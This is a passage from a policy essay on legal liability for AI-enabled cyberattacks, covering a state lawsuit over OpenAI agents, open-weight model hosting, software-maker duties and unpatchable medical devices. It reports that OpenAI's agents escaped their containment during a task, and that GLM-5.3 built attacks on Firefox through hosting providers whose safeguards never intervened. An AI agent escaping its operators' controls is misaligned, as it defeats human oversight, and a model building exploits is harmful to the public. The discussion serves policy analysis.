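The word "foreseeable" will matter. Saxe, who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI's case, told ChinaTalk that people in the industry could have predicted the escape because other developers had had similar incidents. He believed isolating the agents better and having people watch them would have prevented it. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company this happened to could plausibly say it hadn't known.

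The suit concerns agents that OpenAI was running on a task it had set, so nobody had to work out who was behind them. It would be much harder to sue a developer whose model a stranger had downloaded and used to rob a hospital. The developer could say that it didn't choose the victim, that the thief made his own decision, and that he would have used another company's model if this one hadn't existed. The last point is the marginal-risk argument used as a legal defence, and it gets stronger with every model anyone publishes. A Chinese developer with no business in California might not answer the claim. A win for the state would probably make American companies test their agents more carefully but do little about the people who misuse open models.

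The law can reach companies that rent out open-weight models more easily than it can reach the people who use those models. Ament and colleagues ran GLM-5.3 through several such providers, including Z.ai, while it built its attacks on Firefox. They called the work a security exercise but otherwise behaved as a real attacker would, and no provider's safeguards interrupted the work. A law could require these companies to check who their customers are, keep records for a time and act on warnings. Blocking suspicious requests outright would hinder defenders in the same way closed models do.

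Such a rule would not affect criminals who own suitable hardware or find a provider in a country without a similar rule. The rest would have to leave records or buy equipment. That might deter beginners, who are also the most likely to be frightened by a request for identification.

Duties on software makers and their customers would protect against every attacker, whichever model they use. Murphy and Stone explain that companies do too little on their own because much of the damage from a break-in falls on customers and the public, and the company rarely has to pay for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that spending $50,000 a year on security would cut a clinic's yearly chance of a serious break-in from 10% to 5%. If a break-in costs the clinic $600,000, the security work saves it an average of $30,000 a year, which is less than it spends. If the same break-in also costs patients $1 million,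 the work saves the clinic and its patients a combined average of $80,000 a year, which is more than the clinic spends.

A legal duty can close that gap by making the clinic, or the company that sold it the software, liable for the patients' losses. The seller is often the better choice because one fix from it protects thousands of clinics that have no security staff. The Five Eyes agencies want software to be secure by design and by default, which would put more of the work on sellers. Lawmakers would have to be careful with open-source projects because volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on. AI tools already send these volunteers more reports than they can check, and some would rather stop than risk a lawsuit.

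No such duty can protect all equipment. Xiao and colleagues point out that medical devices and industrial controllers often can't take updates at short notice, because they have to keep running or because only the manufacturer can change their software. If the manufacturer of a hospital's scanner has gone out of business, nobody will fix the scanner's flaws, and the hospital has to isolate it from the network or buy a new one.
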